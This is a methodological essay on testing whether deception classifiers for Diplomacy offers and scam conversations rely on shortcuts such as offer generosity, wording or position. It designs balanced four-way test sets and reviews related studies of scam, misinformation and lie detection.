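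Researchers could also change CTRL-D's text and numbers separately. If the score falls when the text asks for a retreat but the numbers stay the same, the BERT part of the classifier is detecting generosity from the wording. If the score falls when only Bait changes, the classifier is detecting generosity from CICERO's numbers. Both versions contain a mismatch between text and numbers that CTRL-D wouldn't normally encounter, so researchers would need to compare these results with the score for the fully edited message.

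UNMASK's label check doesn't work for offers. Qwen3-32B can tell whether two sentences contradict each other, but neither a model nor a person can tell from an edited offer whether France would have kept it, so the plan has to come from a script. Merrill and Srivastava already have a simulated offer negotiation in which the state of the simulation determines the label. A similar program for Diplomacy could supply the plan, the orders and the value of each deal. It could also generate far more pairs than the 27 that were too few to settle the question about BERT.

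## Building a test set where generosity and deception vary independently

In most collections of messages, generous offers and lies tend to occur together, so a classifier that detects only generosity can appear to detect deception. Measuring how often it is right when a message is only generous or only deceptive requires a test set with all four combinations: generous lies, generous honest offers, ordinary lies and ordinary honest offers.

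### Four versions of each scenario

Each scenario starts from a fixed board and a fixed history between the players. A script then independently varies what the French player asks in return for supporting England into Belgium (nothing or Holland) and what the French player plans to do (give the support or move the army in Picardy to Burgundy).

The classifier also needs evidence of the plan, because otherwise the honest and deceptive versions would be identical. Suppose the evidence is a message to Germany. In the honest versions, the French player writes that the army in Picardy will stay and the army in Paris will go to Burgundy. In the deceptive versions, the player writes the same sentence with Picardy and Paris swapped. Both sentences contain the same words, so a classifier can't detect the lie by counting words or looking for the name of a territory.

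The script also has to make the French player truthful with Germany. If 20% of the French players who kept their word to England were misleading Germany instead, even a perfect reader of this evidence would be right only 90% of the time.

The table shows how often an invented classifier flags the offer in each version.

| | Deceptive sender | Honest sender |
|---|---|---|
| Generous offer | 0.90 | 0.78 |
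| Ordinary offer | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The generosity effect is the average difference between the rows, and the deception effect is the average difference between the columns:

generosity effect = ½ [(0.90 − 0.22) + (0.78 − 0.08)] = 0.69

deception effect = ½ [(0.90 − 0.78) + (0.22 − 0.08)] = 0.13

Making the offer generous therefore raises the flag rate by 69 percentage points, while lying raises it by only 13. The deception effect would be zero for a classifier like CTRL-D, which never receives the message to Germany.

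An ordinary test set can hide a classifier's reliance on generous offers. The classifier here flags 90% of lies that contain generous offers and 22% of other lies. It passes 22% of honest messages that contain generous offers and 92% of other honest messages. Suppose 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest messages in the test set contain generous offers. The classifier then flags 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 83% of lies and passes 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 85% of honest messages, for a mean accuracy of about 84% over the two classes. On a balanced set, where half of each class is generous, it flags 56% of lies and passes 57% of honest messages, so its mean accuracy is about 57%. If only 10% of lies and 90% of honest messages were generous, its mean accuracy would be about 29%.

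One formula gives all three results. Let *d* be the share of lies that are generous minus the share of honest messages that are generous. When those two shares add up to one, as they do here:

mean accuracy = ½ + ½ (deception effect + *d* × generosity effect)

On the balanced set *d* is zero, so only the deception effect can lift accuracy above 50%.

### What the flag rates can and can't settle

The earlier odds calculation showed that generosity should have some effect on a classifier's output. Flag rates can't show whether that effect is too large, because a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. The test should therefore record the scores as well.

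A classifier might flag both the deceptive version and its honest twin but always score the deceptive one higher. The scores then show that it has detected the evidence and needs a different threshold, which is an easier problem to fix.

Reweighting the four flag rates also gives an estimate of how the classifier would do in real games, where lies and generous offers are both much rarer. With the earlier rates (5% of messages are lies, and 40% of lies and 10% of honest messages are generous), the classifier would flag about 25 of the 50 lies in 1,000 messages and about 140 of the 950 honest messages, for a precision of about 15%. This assumes that the flag rates measured on scripted messages also hold in real games.

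### Reporting each group separately

An average can hide a group in which the classifier nearly always fails, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. The hypothetical classifier is right on 90% of generous lies and 92% of ordinary honest offers, but on only 22% of both generous honest offers and ordinary lies, so its worst-group accuracy is 22%. A coin toss would score 50%, and the rule "flag every generous offer" would score zero.

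In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed one group for each combination of cue and label. For pairs of sentences, this gave six groups, since each of the three labels could occur with or without negation. BERT was right on 82.5% of test examples overall but only 65.7% in its worst group. It had labelled at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, so the weakness appeared only on new examples. The smallest training group, in which the second sentence contained a negation but still followed from the first, had 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

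They also trained BERT to minimise its loss on the worst group. This helped only when they stopped training early, which raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

Worst-group accuracy is still a standard measure, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses it as the main one for both text and image classifiers. But a group can contain very different examples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of examples within the smallest group changed. Generous honest offers might come from a close ally or from a player who is nearly beaten and has little left to bargain with, and a classifier could handle one kind well and the other badly.

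The lowest group accuracy also tends to be too low in a small test. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% in all four groups, and each group had 25 messages, the worst group would score about 72% on average. It is best to publish all four accuracies with their counts.

### Rental fraud: crossing the facts with the wording

The closest published example of this design is a study of rental fraud. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models that protect users from scams respond to what is wrong with a transaction or to how suspicious it sounds. It uses 300 invented conversations between a renter and a letting contact, built from 20 fictional settings, each with five versions of the facts and three of the wording.

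The five versions of the facts were:

- **Legitimate:** nothing is wrong.
- **No authority:** the contact is not who they claim to be, or doesn't represent the company.
- **No control of the property:** the contact may be a real employee, but has no say over this particular flat.
- **Too little verification:** nobody has disproved the contact's claims, but the evidence isn't good enough to act on.
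- **Wrong payment route:** the contact and the flat are genuine, but the renter is told to pay through an unauthorised channel.

Neutral wording gives ordinary procedural steps. Overt-risk wording adds pressure, such as a warning that the review batch "closes this afternoon". The third kind, which Xu and colleagues call legitimacy-preserving, adds polished administrative detail about dashboards and processing. The facts, the number and order of messages, and the point at which the contact asks for documents and a fee had to stay the same across all three wordings. Legitimate conversations also came in all three, so urgency did not indicate whether a case was a scam.

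Five models read the conversations as they unfolded. After each message from the contact, the model chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the part of the transaction it judged to be at fault. Any choice other than "continue" counted as an intervention.

Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 14 of 80 scams (17.5%) with neutral wording, 18 (22.5%) with legitimacy-preserving wording, and 26 (32.5%) with overt-risk wording. The facts were the same in all three versions, so the 15-point rise from neutral to overt-risk wording suggests that Llama was reacting to the pressure in the wording. The size of the effect is uncertain because the confidence intervals for those two rates overlap (9% to 29% and 19% to 49%).

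Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much steadier. Under each of the three wordings, it named the right fault at its first intervention in 65 of 80 scams (81.3%). Some individual cases could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out, but wording had little overall effect.

### False alarms and warnings for the wrong reason

A model that intervened in every conversation would also be unaffected by wording, so the results on legitimate cases matter just as much.

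| | Interventions in 240 scams | Right fault named | Wrong fault named | Interventions in 60 legitimate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 28 | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 120 | 107 | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 133 | 82 | 51 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 | 195 | 36 | 1 |

Llama intervened in 31.7% of legitimate cases but only 24.2% of scams, so its deception effect was about −7.5 percentage points, compared with about 95 for Claude. Overt-risk wording added 15 points to Llama's intervention rate. Llama also named a fault in 53 of the 60 legitimate conversations, including 34 in which it let the renter continue.

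Xu and colleagues don't divide the legitimate cases by wording, so they report no separate result for legitimate conversations that sound suspicious, which correspond to generous honest offers. That group would contain only 20 conversations, but it would show whether pressure alone causes false alarms.

Many of the correct warnings in the table also had the wrong explanation. Claude named the wrong fault in 36 of its 231 interventions, and in 35 of those the contact had no control of the property. GPT-4o intervened in 15 such cases and never identified the problem. A renter who is told to check the payment site might find that it is genuine and pay, even though the contact has no right to let the flat. A BERT-style classifier gives only a score, with no explanation to check, so testing whether it responds to the right fault requires matched versions of each scenario.

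Good results on rental fraud did not carry over to a smaller test with 100 job-search conversations. Claude intervened in 96% of the scams but also in 17 of the 20 legitimate cases (85%). GPT-4.1 mini raised no false alarms but intervened in only 56% of the scams.

The design has some weaknesses. The language is repetitive because a program assembled the conversations from a plan, and the overt-risk wording is fairly mild. The description of the evidence is also unclear. Xu and colleagues write that the public records stay the same across all 15 versions of a setting, but in their examples the records expose some of the scams. If the legitimate versions contained the same incriminating records, some of the false alarms would be reasonable. None of the wordings makes the flat a better deal, so the test covers wording cues but not offer value. Adding a version with the same facts at half the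 usual rent would test offer value too.

### Resampling whole scenarios

Versions of one scenario share a setting, so a classifier that mishandles one is likely to mishandle others. Treating them as independent usually makes a result look more certain than it is. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole settings:

1. Draw 20 settings at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
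2. Keep all 15 conversations from every setting drawn, and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For Llama's intervention rate of 24.2%, this gives an interval from 13% to 37%, roughly what 50 independent conversations would produce. Treating the 240 scams as independent would have given about 19% to 30%.

Resampling doesn't always widen the interval. GPT-4.1 mini intervened in about the same share of scams in every setting, and its interval (45% to 55%) is slightly narrower than the one for independent conversations. Resampling also understates the uncertainty when a model never intervenes. Every resample of Qwen's results gave zero, so its interval is 0% to 0%, but we can't conclude from 240 scams that its true rate is exactly zero.

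*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for grouped questions without resampling. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points when Miller accounted for the shared passages and 0.44 when he didn't. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole groups.

### Harmless conversations that resemble scams

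Building only the honest half of the design takes less work. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* tested its scam detector on 76 harmless conversations that resemble scams, and the detector raised five false alarms. The researchers wrote these conversations to open with a pretext a scammer might use and then end innocently. They left out links, phone numbers, email addresses and brand impersonation, so the detector had to rely on the conversation itself.

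| Kind of conversation | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Message to a wrong number | 2 of 10 |
| Family emergency | 1 of 9 |
| Finance or cryptocurrency | 1 of 9 |
| Buying gift cards | 1 of 10 |
| Bank alert | 0 of 10 |
| Marketplace haggling | 0 of 10 |
| Recruiter | 0 of 9 |
| Customer support | 0 of 9 |

The overall false-alarm rate was 6.6%, compared with 2.7% (4 of 150) on the benchmark's harmless conversations, most of which were everyday dialogue. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The rates for single categories are even less certain. For example, there were no false alarms in ten haggling conversations, but the true rate could be as high as 28%.

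These numbers are still encouraging, because people find harmless conversations difficult to recognise. When the same researchers showed 12 conversations to 100 people, participants recognised 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the harmless ones, with "not sure" counted as wrong. The people and the detector judged different conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

The set has no scams matched to its harmless conversations, so it can measure false alarms but not the effect of deception. The opposite case, deception that looks ordinary, also needs testing. *ScamWorld* (2026), which sends AI agents to fraudulent and legitimate websites, found that the hardest frauds for the agents look like ordinary shops asking for an ordinary payment. The agents completed nearly all their tasks on the legitimate sites, so those that avoided fraud didn't do so simply by refusing to act.

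### Reversing the cue between training and test

In misinformation research, *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a harsher test. It divided existing collections of true and false posts so that a cue predicted one label in training and the opposite label in the test. For example, the false posts might be negative in tone during training and positive in the test. The cues were sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (a measure of how well a language model predicts the text).

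The results varied widely. On a set of Twitter rumours called Pheme, DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 89.7% after training on a random sample but 31.0% when sentiment reversed. On tweets about vaccines, the same reversal lowered its accuracy only from 96.1% to 90.2%. On a set of COVID-19 conspiracy tweets, reversing the style raised its accuracy from 50% to 100%. Some of these tests must have been very small, since the two scores on one set of celebrity gossip, 47.6% and 57.1%, match 10 and 12 correct answers out of 21.

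Wan and colleagues also created cues by having Llama 3 8B rewrite true and false texts in contrasting ways, such as positive and negative or formal and informal. They again reversed the link between cue and label in the test. The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets.

| | Original texts | Sentiment reversed | Formality reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
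| DeBERTa | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3, prompted only | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |
| Mistral, prompted only | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |

A score of 9% is far below chance, so BERT was following the cue almost every time. Another check supports this, since DeBERTa became better at classifying the sentiment of unrelated texts after training on the sentiment-altered misinformation data.

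The prompted models hardly changed, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such models capture deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that nobody trained them on the misleading examples, so they couldn't learn the false link. They also did little better than guessing on the original texts.

The size of BERT's drop is partly due to the design, because every training example fitted the cue and BERT could reduce its loss without learning anything else. The result shows how readily a classifier learns a shortcut that fits all its training data, but not how much a classifier trained on ordinary data relies on that shortcut. A better way to measure that reliance is to train the classifier as usual and then test it on a balanced set.

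Wan and colleagues also asked Llama to make texts sound as if a young or an old person, or a man or a woman, had written them. Reversing these cues hardly affected the detectors, but expert readers couldn't recognise the supposed author's age or gender either, so Llama had probably failed to create the cues. People who know the game should therefore confirm that the offers meant to be generous are more generous before anyone concludes that a classifier ignores generosity.

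### Scripted messages and natural messages

Scripted scenarios provide groups of equal size with known labels, but their liars lie only in ways the author imagined. The French player in the script contradicts the offer in a message to Germany, whereas a careful liar would tell Germany nothing useful. A classifier could pass the scripted test and still miss most of the lies people tell.

Natural messages contain those lies, but some of the groups the test needs are rare. With the invented rates above, only 20 of every 1,000 messages are generous lies, so collecting 100 of them would take 5,000 labelled messages. Generous offers in real games also differ from other messages in ways that selecting equal numbers from each group doesn't remove. For example, they may come more often from weak players or late in the game.

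When deceptive and honest examples differ in a measurable way, it helps to compare examples that are similar in that respect. In the scam benchmark that came with the 76 harmless conversations, the median scam had 14 messages and the median harmless conversation had 8, so the researchers calculated results separately for short, medium and long conversations. Among conversations of eight messages or fewer, the detector still caught 96.3% of scams and wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless conversations, so length can't explain most of its success. A test on Diplomacy messages could likewise group results by season, the sender's strength and the sender's identity.

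Scripted scenarios should come first because they can expose a shortcut with relatively few examples. If the classifier flags generous honest offers there, the next step is to check for the same errors on natural messages with high Bait, CTRL-D's measure of offer value. False alarms in both sets would be strong evidence of a shortcut. If they appear only in the scripted messages, the scripted offers may be unlike any that players make.

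### How many scenarios to write

The number of scenarios depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Adapting Miller's formula to the four-version design gives:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²

Here *n* is the number of scenarios and δ is the smallest deception effect that matters. The two constants give a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one of size δ. To get *v*, the researcher subtracts the flag rate for each scenario's two honest versions from the rate for its two deceptive ones, then takes the variance of that difference across scenarios.

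For the invented classifier, *v* is about 0.127 if the four versions vary independently. A pilot with a few dozen scenarios would give a more realistic value.

| Smallest deception effect to detect | Scenarios | Messages to England |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percentage points | 59 | 236 |
| 10 percentage points | 100 | 400 |
| 5 percentage points | 398 | 1,592 |

With 20 scenarios, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 22 points or more. Writing new scenarios would help more than writing extra versions of those 20, because the extra versions would share boards and histories.

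Measuring the false-alarm rate often requires a larger test. To estimate a rate of around 5% to within 2 percentage points, a researcher needs about 460 generous honest offers, each from a different scenario. Not all of these scenarios need the other three versions, so the extra work is moderate. The researcher should fix both sample sizes before running the classifier, because stopping as soon as the results look convincing makes a chance difference much more likely to be mistaken for a real one.

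## Checks that apply to classifiers of conversations

A classifier needs more than one message to detect that the French player's offer to England contradicts a message to Germany or follows a broken promise. Earlier messages helped Peskov and colleagues' best Diplomacy model. But conversations also add shortcuts, since a classifier may recognise a habitual liar's style, learn that lies tend to come late in a long exchange, or pick up a later complaint that reveals the lie. It may also ignore everything except the offer.

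### Damaging the conversation history

One way to test whether a model uses earlier messages is to alter them and see how its predictions change. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) did this with small models that predict the next reply in a conversation. They trained the models on intact conversations, then shuffled, reversed or removed parts of the history during testing. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the real reply a higher probability.

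The table shows how much perplexity rose for two kinds of conversation. In the second kind, two people compare lists of friends to find a friend they have in common.

| Conversations | Model | Perplexity, intact history | Turns shuffled | Words shuffled within turns | Only the last turn kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | LSTM with attention | 29.65 | +2.54 | +2.82 | +4.76 |
| Everyday chat | Transformer | 28.73 | +0.82 | +0.15 | +3.28 |
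| Finding a shared friend | LSTM with attention | 10.60 | +1.24 | +2.35 | +32.13 |
| Finding a shared friend | Transformer | 10.63 | +1.06 | +0.07 | +20.11 |

Scrambling the words hardly affected the transformer, the type of network BERT also uses. Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models left much of the available information unused. But on the friend-finding task, the transformer's perplexity nearly tripled without the earlier turns, so it did use their content, though not the order. A model can therefore seem to ignore its history if it is tested only by shuffling. These transformers had only two layers and no pre-training, so BERT may behave differently.

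In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) tested a model that predicts whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack. In discussions where the model had given a warning, they shuffled the comments before the one that triggered it. About a fifth of the warnings on Wikipedia and 12% of those on Reddit disappeared. These figures may overstate how much the model depends on order, because the comment that first triggers a warning may raise the score only just above the threshold, where a small disturbance can bring it back down.

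They also shuffled the comments in both training and testing, so that the model was trained on the same kind of scrambled discussions it was tested on. Comment order helped only a little, since accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.0% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on Reddit.

The order of messages and moves can still matter a lot in a particular negotiation. If the French player promises to stay out of the Channel and then moves a fleet there, the player has broken a promise, but the same promise made after the fleet arrives is a peace offer.

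### Small averages and decisive messages

The order of a conversation also affects more recent language models' answers. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), reordering the turns changed 8.5% to 18.5% of two Gemini models' answers on synthetic dialogue tests.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced earlier messages instead of shuffling them. They gave five language models tasks whose instructions arrived over several messages, then replayed the conversations with each model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". On a scale from 0 to 1, performance rose by only 0.027 on average. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was almost the same whether the replacement was short (0.069) or as long as the original reply (0.068), so simply having less text didn't cause the gain.

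The average effect was small, but some effects were large. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it got all the instructions at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing. But among the 157 conversations with a simple right or wrong outcome, 48.4% had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Some of these successes could be luck, since each conversation got about six attempts, so they also reran some of one model's conversations without edits. Editing helped more than rerunning did.

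Removing earlier messages could likewise have hardly any average effect on a deception classifier, even though one contradiction is decisive. Many messages also don't need their history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that 36.4% of users' messages in long chats with AI models made sense alone. The models often answered as well with only the previous exchange as with the whole conversation, but they did worse with no history. The history test should therefore focus on offers for which an earlier message provides evidence.

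The result also depends on the measure. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, returned to the task of predicting personal attacks and found that models without earlier comments came within 2.5% of the full models' accuracy. The gap was about 6% on a measure they call recovery, which is the share of discussions in which the model rightly withdraws a warning minus the share in which it wrongly does so. A Diplomacy classifier could be tested in a similar way by checking whether its score falls after the French player keeps a promise.

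### Separating players, games and names

A classifier that has learned one frequent liar's habits will do well on a test set that includes more of that player's messages. Each player's messages should therefore be either all in the training set or all in the test set.

All messages from one game also have to be on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the training set might include England's complaint that France lied about Belgium, while the test set includes the lie itself. Games that share a player have to stay together too.

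Topic and length need a different check. In the Wikipedia data that Tran and colleagues used, each discussion that ended in an attack is paired with one of similar length from the same discussion page that stayed civil, so a classifier can't infer the label from topic or length. Both discussions in a pair go on the same side of the split between training and test data, because a classifier that had learned to associate a topic with one discussion's label would otherwise tend to get the other wrong. Researchers could match each deceptive Diplomacy offer with an honest one about the same province, made in the same season and after a similar number of messages.

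Names can also reveal which player or game a message comes from. Researchers can mask them, but each name needs the same placeholder throughout, or the classifier can't tell that two messages are about the same army. Masking also removes relevant information, such as that Belgium is a supply centre in Diplomacy, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier was using a shortcut.

Swapping the speakers tests whether the classifier keeps track of who said what. Suppose England wrote to France earlier, "You promised me support last spring and never gave it." This is evidence against France, but if France had written it to England, it would be evidence against England. A classifier that scores France's next offer the same in both cases isn't using the complaint properly.

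### Mafia: one role for the whole game

In the game Mafia, one or two players secretly belong to the mafia. Each night they choose someone to eliminate, and each day the surviving players discuss whom to vote out. *Putting the Con in Context* (2022) tested whether language models could identify the mafia from the daytime conversation. The researchers recruited 460 people online, gave them fake names and analysed 44 games, using 39 for training and five for evaluation.

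The baseline was a BERT classifier that received only the messages of the player it was classifying. A second BERT classifier scored each message together with everything said before it. A third model, built on GPT-2, compared how probable each message would be from a mafia member and from a bystander. In the table, the counts of mafia found are whole numbers that fit the published scores. Rank 0 is the most suspicious player in a game.

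| | Mafia found, out of 10 | Average rank of mafia within their game |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.6 expected | 3.4 |
| BERT, the player's own messages | 4 | 3.0 |
| BERT, each message with earlier conversation | 5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2, each message with earlier conversation | 5 | 2.0 |

The better models were 74% accurate, but a program that called all 39 players bystanders would be just as accurate. These models found only one more mafia member than the baseline. The rankings are more encouraging, though five games are too few to show how much the conversation helps.

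Because the evaluation games were separate and the names were fake, the models probably couldn't succeed by remembering particular people. But the design can't distinguish lying from having the mafia role, because every message from a mafia member counts as deceptive, even a greeting. Mafia members also know everyone's role and want different people eliminated than the other players do, which could affect even their truthful messages.

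Among players who said anything, mafia members wrote an average of 9.2 messages and bystanders 5.3. One likely reason is that the mafia eliminate bystanders at night, and eliminated players leave the conversation. A classifier that receives all of a player's messages could therefore identify mafia members partly from who survived.

The difference in message counts could also explain why mafia members mentioned other players more often, which was one of the features the researchers identified. In a sample of games that they labelled by hand, mafia members mentioned other players 2.00 times each on average, and bystanders 1.06 times. That ratio is close to the ratio of their message counts, so mafia members may not mention others any more often per message. In one evaluation game, GPT-2 gave its highest mafia probability, 0.98, to a bystander who often mentioned and accused others.

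Comparing the same number of first-day messages from each player would remove most of the survival cue. Having the same people play both roles would help separate the effects of role from those of personal style. But detecting lies still requires a label for each statement, as in Peskov and colleagues' Diplomacy data.

### Position, endings and the other speaker

*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a classifier can learn just from position in a conversation. The researchers turned victims' reports into 11,573 scam conversations and had models predict whether the scammer was about to enter the final stage, such as asking for money. They scored the models by AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

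A model that received only the number of the current round scored 77.6, while a fine-tuned BERT given the text scored 83.4. The round number alone was enough to achieve about 83% of BERT's advantage over chance. This doesn't prove that BERT relied on the round number. Comparing only turns from the same round would show how much the text adds.

Four language models that were not trained on the data scored between 63.3 and 69.9, below the position-only model. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the language models struggle to follow how a scam develops. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these models could not learn how long conversations in this dataset usually last.

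The end of a conversation can reveal the label. Tran and colleagues hid the final comment because it contains the personal attack. In Diplomacy, England's angry message after a betrayal would give away the earlier lie, so the classifier should receive only what was available when the French player made the offer. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their rental fraud test by showing the models one message at a time.

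Researchers have to use the same rule to decide where to cut off conversations with honest and deceptive offers. If they cut off deceptive conversations just before the betrayal but let honest ones run to the end of the game, conversation length would predict the label.

A classifier can also use the other speaker's words as a shortcut. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) found that, on three datasets of interviews used to train depression detectors, models given only the interviewer's questions often matched or beat models given only the participant's answers. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), which examines one of these datasets, found that the model given only the questions focused on short passages late in the interview, where the interviewer asks more personal questions about mental health. Interviewers often adapt their questions to probe for symptoms, so a question may reveal what the interviewer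 already suspects.

In a negotiation, England might ask, "Are you sure you aren't moving to Burgundy?" The question could be legitimate evidence of deception if England had heard something from Germany. But a tool that warns England only because England is already suspicious gives England no new information. Training a model on the recipient's messages alone would show how well that suspicion predicts the label.

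### Italian court hearings

*BERTective* (Fornaciari, Poesio and colleagues, 2021) tested which parts of a conversation help detect lies in Italian criminal hearings. The data contains 3,015 statements by people under questioning, 945 of them labelled false. The researchers tested on one hearing at a time and kept that hearing out of training.

The table shows results for models that combine BERT with additional transformer layers. The score is macro F1, from 0 to 100.

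| Text the model receives | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The statement alone | 66.6 |
| With the same speaker's previous statement in that turn | 67.2 |
| With all the speaker's earlier statements in that turn | 66.6 |
| With the previous statement, whoever made it | 65.0 |
| With the previous three statements, whoever made them | 61.6 |
| With the questioner's whole previous turn | 64.7 |

Fornaciari and colleagues conclude that context helps only if it is close to the statement and comes from the same speaker. The evidence that it helps at all is weak. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.3%, or about 28 more correct answers out of 3,015. They tested the result for significance against older models, not against the same model without context. Only 921 of the statements had an earlier statement by the same speaker in that turn, so separate results for those would be more informative.

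The results show more clearly that including the questioner's words made the models worse. Questions can still contain useful evidence, since a bare "no" is impossible to judge without the question. The models may have had too little data to learn how questions and answers relate.

They also report that BERT alone didn't capture the cues to deception. With a single output layer on top, it scored 45.6, not much better than the 40.7 for labelling nothing as false. But they kept BERT's weights fixed to save computation, so the result shows only that its ready-made vectors weren't enough for a simple output layer. A fine-tuned BERT might still learn the cues.

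Of the three-word phrases, "I don't remember" was by far the strongest sign of a false statement. It may be real evidence in court, where claiming to have forgotten is a fairly safe lie, but it would be of little use for judging offers.

### Scam conversations before the request for money

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of Scams*, looked for a sign of deception in how two speakers relate to each other. They measured alignment, meaning how similar a message and its reply are. For word choice, they divided the number of content words that both messages use by the number that appear in either:

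lexical alignment = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If the French player writes "My army will support your fleet" and England replies "My fleet needs support", the messages share two of their four distinct content words, so the alignment is 0.5. The researchers also compared the messages' grammar, and compared their meaning by measuring the similarity of vectors that represent them. A fourth measure compares running averages of each speaker's vectors to test whether the two are still talking about the same situation.

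One study took 47 real scam conversations and kept the 40 rounds before the scammer first raised a request involving money, so the request couldn't affect the results. Alignment in words and grammar stayed roughly level, but alignment in meaning and situation fell over the last ten rounds.

This analysis included no honest conversations, so the fall in alignment may not be specific to scams. In one example, a scammer sends a long account of military retirement paperwork and the victim answers, "Then everything sounds very positive." A friend's long story about real paperwork might get an equally short reply. Measuring alignment in honest conversations that change subject or turn to money would test this.

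Mao and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge 20 conversations, half of them scams. Their F1 score was 0.61 without help, 0.63 with keyword alerts, and 0.82 when they saw all four alignment scores and a hint about the pattern. The last improvement is large, but the scams came from the collection in which the researchers had found the pattern.

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) tests how early a system called EARS can identify which of 18 kinds of scam a bank customer is describing to an employee. The 1,115 conversations are synthetic but based on real calls. EARS was right about 56% to 58% of the time at the first turn with relevant evidence. Its accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points one turn later and reached 78% to 79% after six turns.

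Some of the later improvement could come from the employee. In the paper's example, the employee tells the customer that this looks like an impostor scam, and the customer replies, "It was a scam, then." EARS receives only the customer's side, but the customer can repeat the employee's conclusion. Stopping each conversation before the employee gives an opinion would remove this leak.

Ma and colleagues also had a language model reword the training conversations in different styles, while another model checked that the kind of scam stayed the same. This raised F1 by 2 to 4 points, depending on the encoder, so varied wording is useful in training. To measure how much EARS depends on wording, they would need to reword the test conversations too and check whether its answers change.

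### Checks for an offer-based detector

The table shows how these checks apply to a detector that receives the French player's offer along with earlier messages. Testing on new players and games should come first, but it can't show whether the detector uses the conversation, because generous offers may predict lies among new players too.

Most of the checks use offers for which the history contains evidence against the French player. Changing an irrelevant message serves as a placebo.

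| Check | Expected if the detector uses the conversation | Expected if it only reacts to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain it without earlier messages | It catches fewer lies at the same false-alarm rate | Its results stay about the same |
| Replace the message that contradicts the offer with a neutral one | The score falls | The score stays the same |
| Replace an irrelevant message with another of the same length | The score barely changes | The score stays the same |
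| Reverse a promise and the move that broke it | The score falls, because the promise now comes after the move | The score stays the same |
| Swap who complained about a broken promise | The score for France's offer falls | The score stays the same |
| Use the history from a different game | It loses much of its advantage over an offer-only model | It has no such advantage to lose |
| Keep the contradiction but make the offer less generous | The score stays well above that of the same offer without the contradiction | The score falls to the level of any ordinary offer |
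| Keep the offer but replace the history with a record of kept promises | The score falls | The score stays high if the offer is generous |
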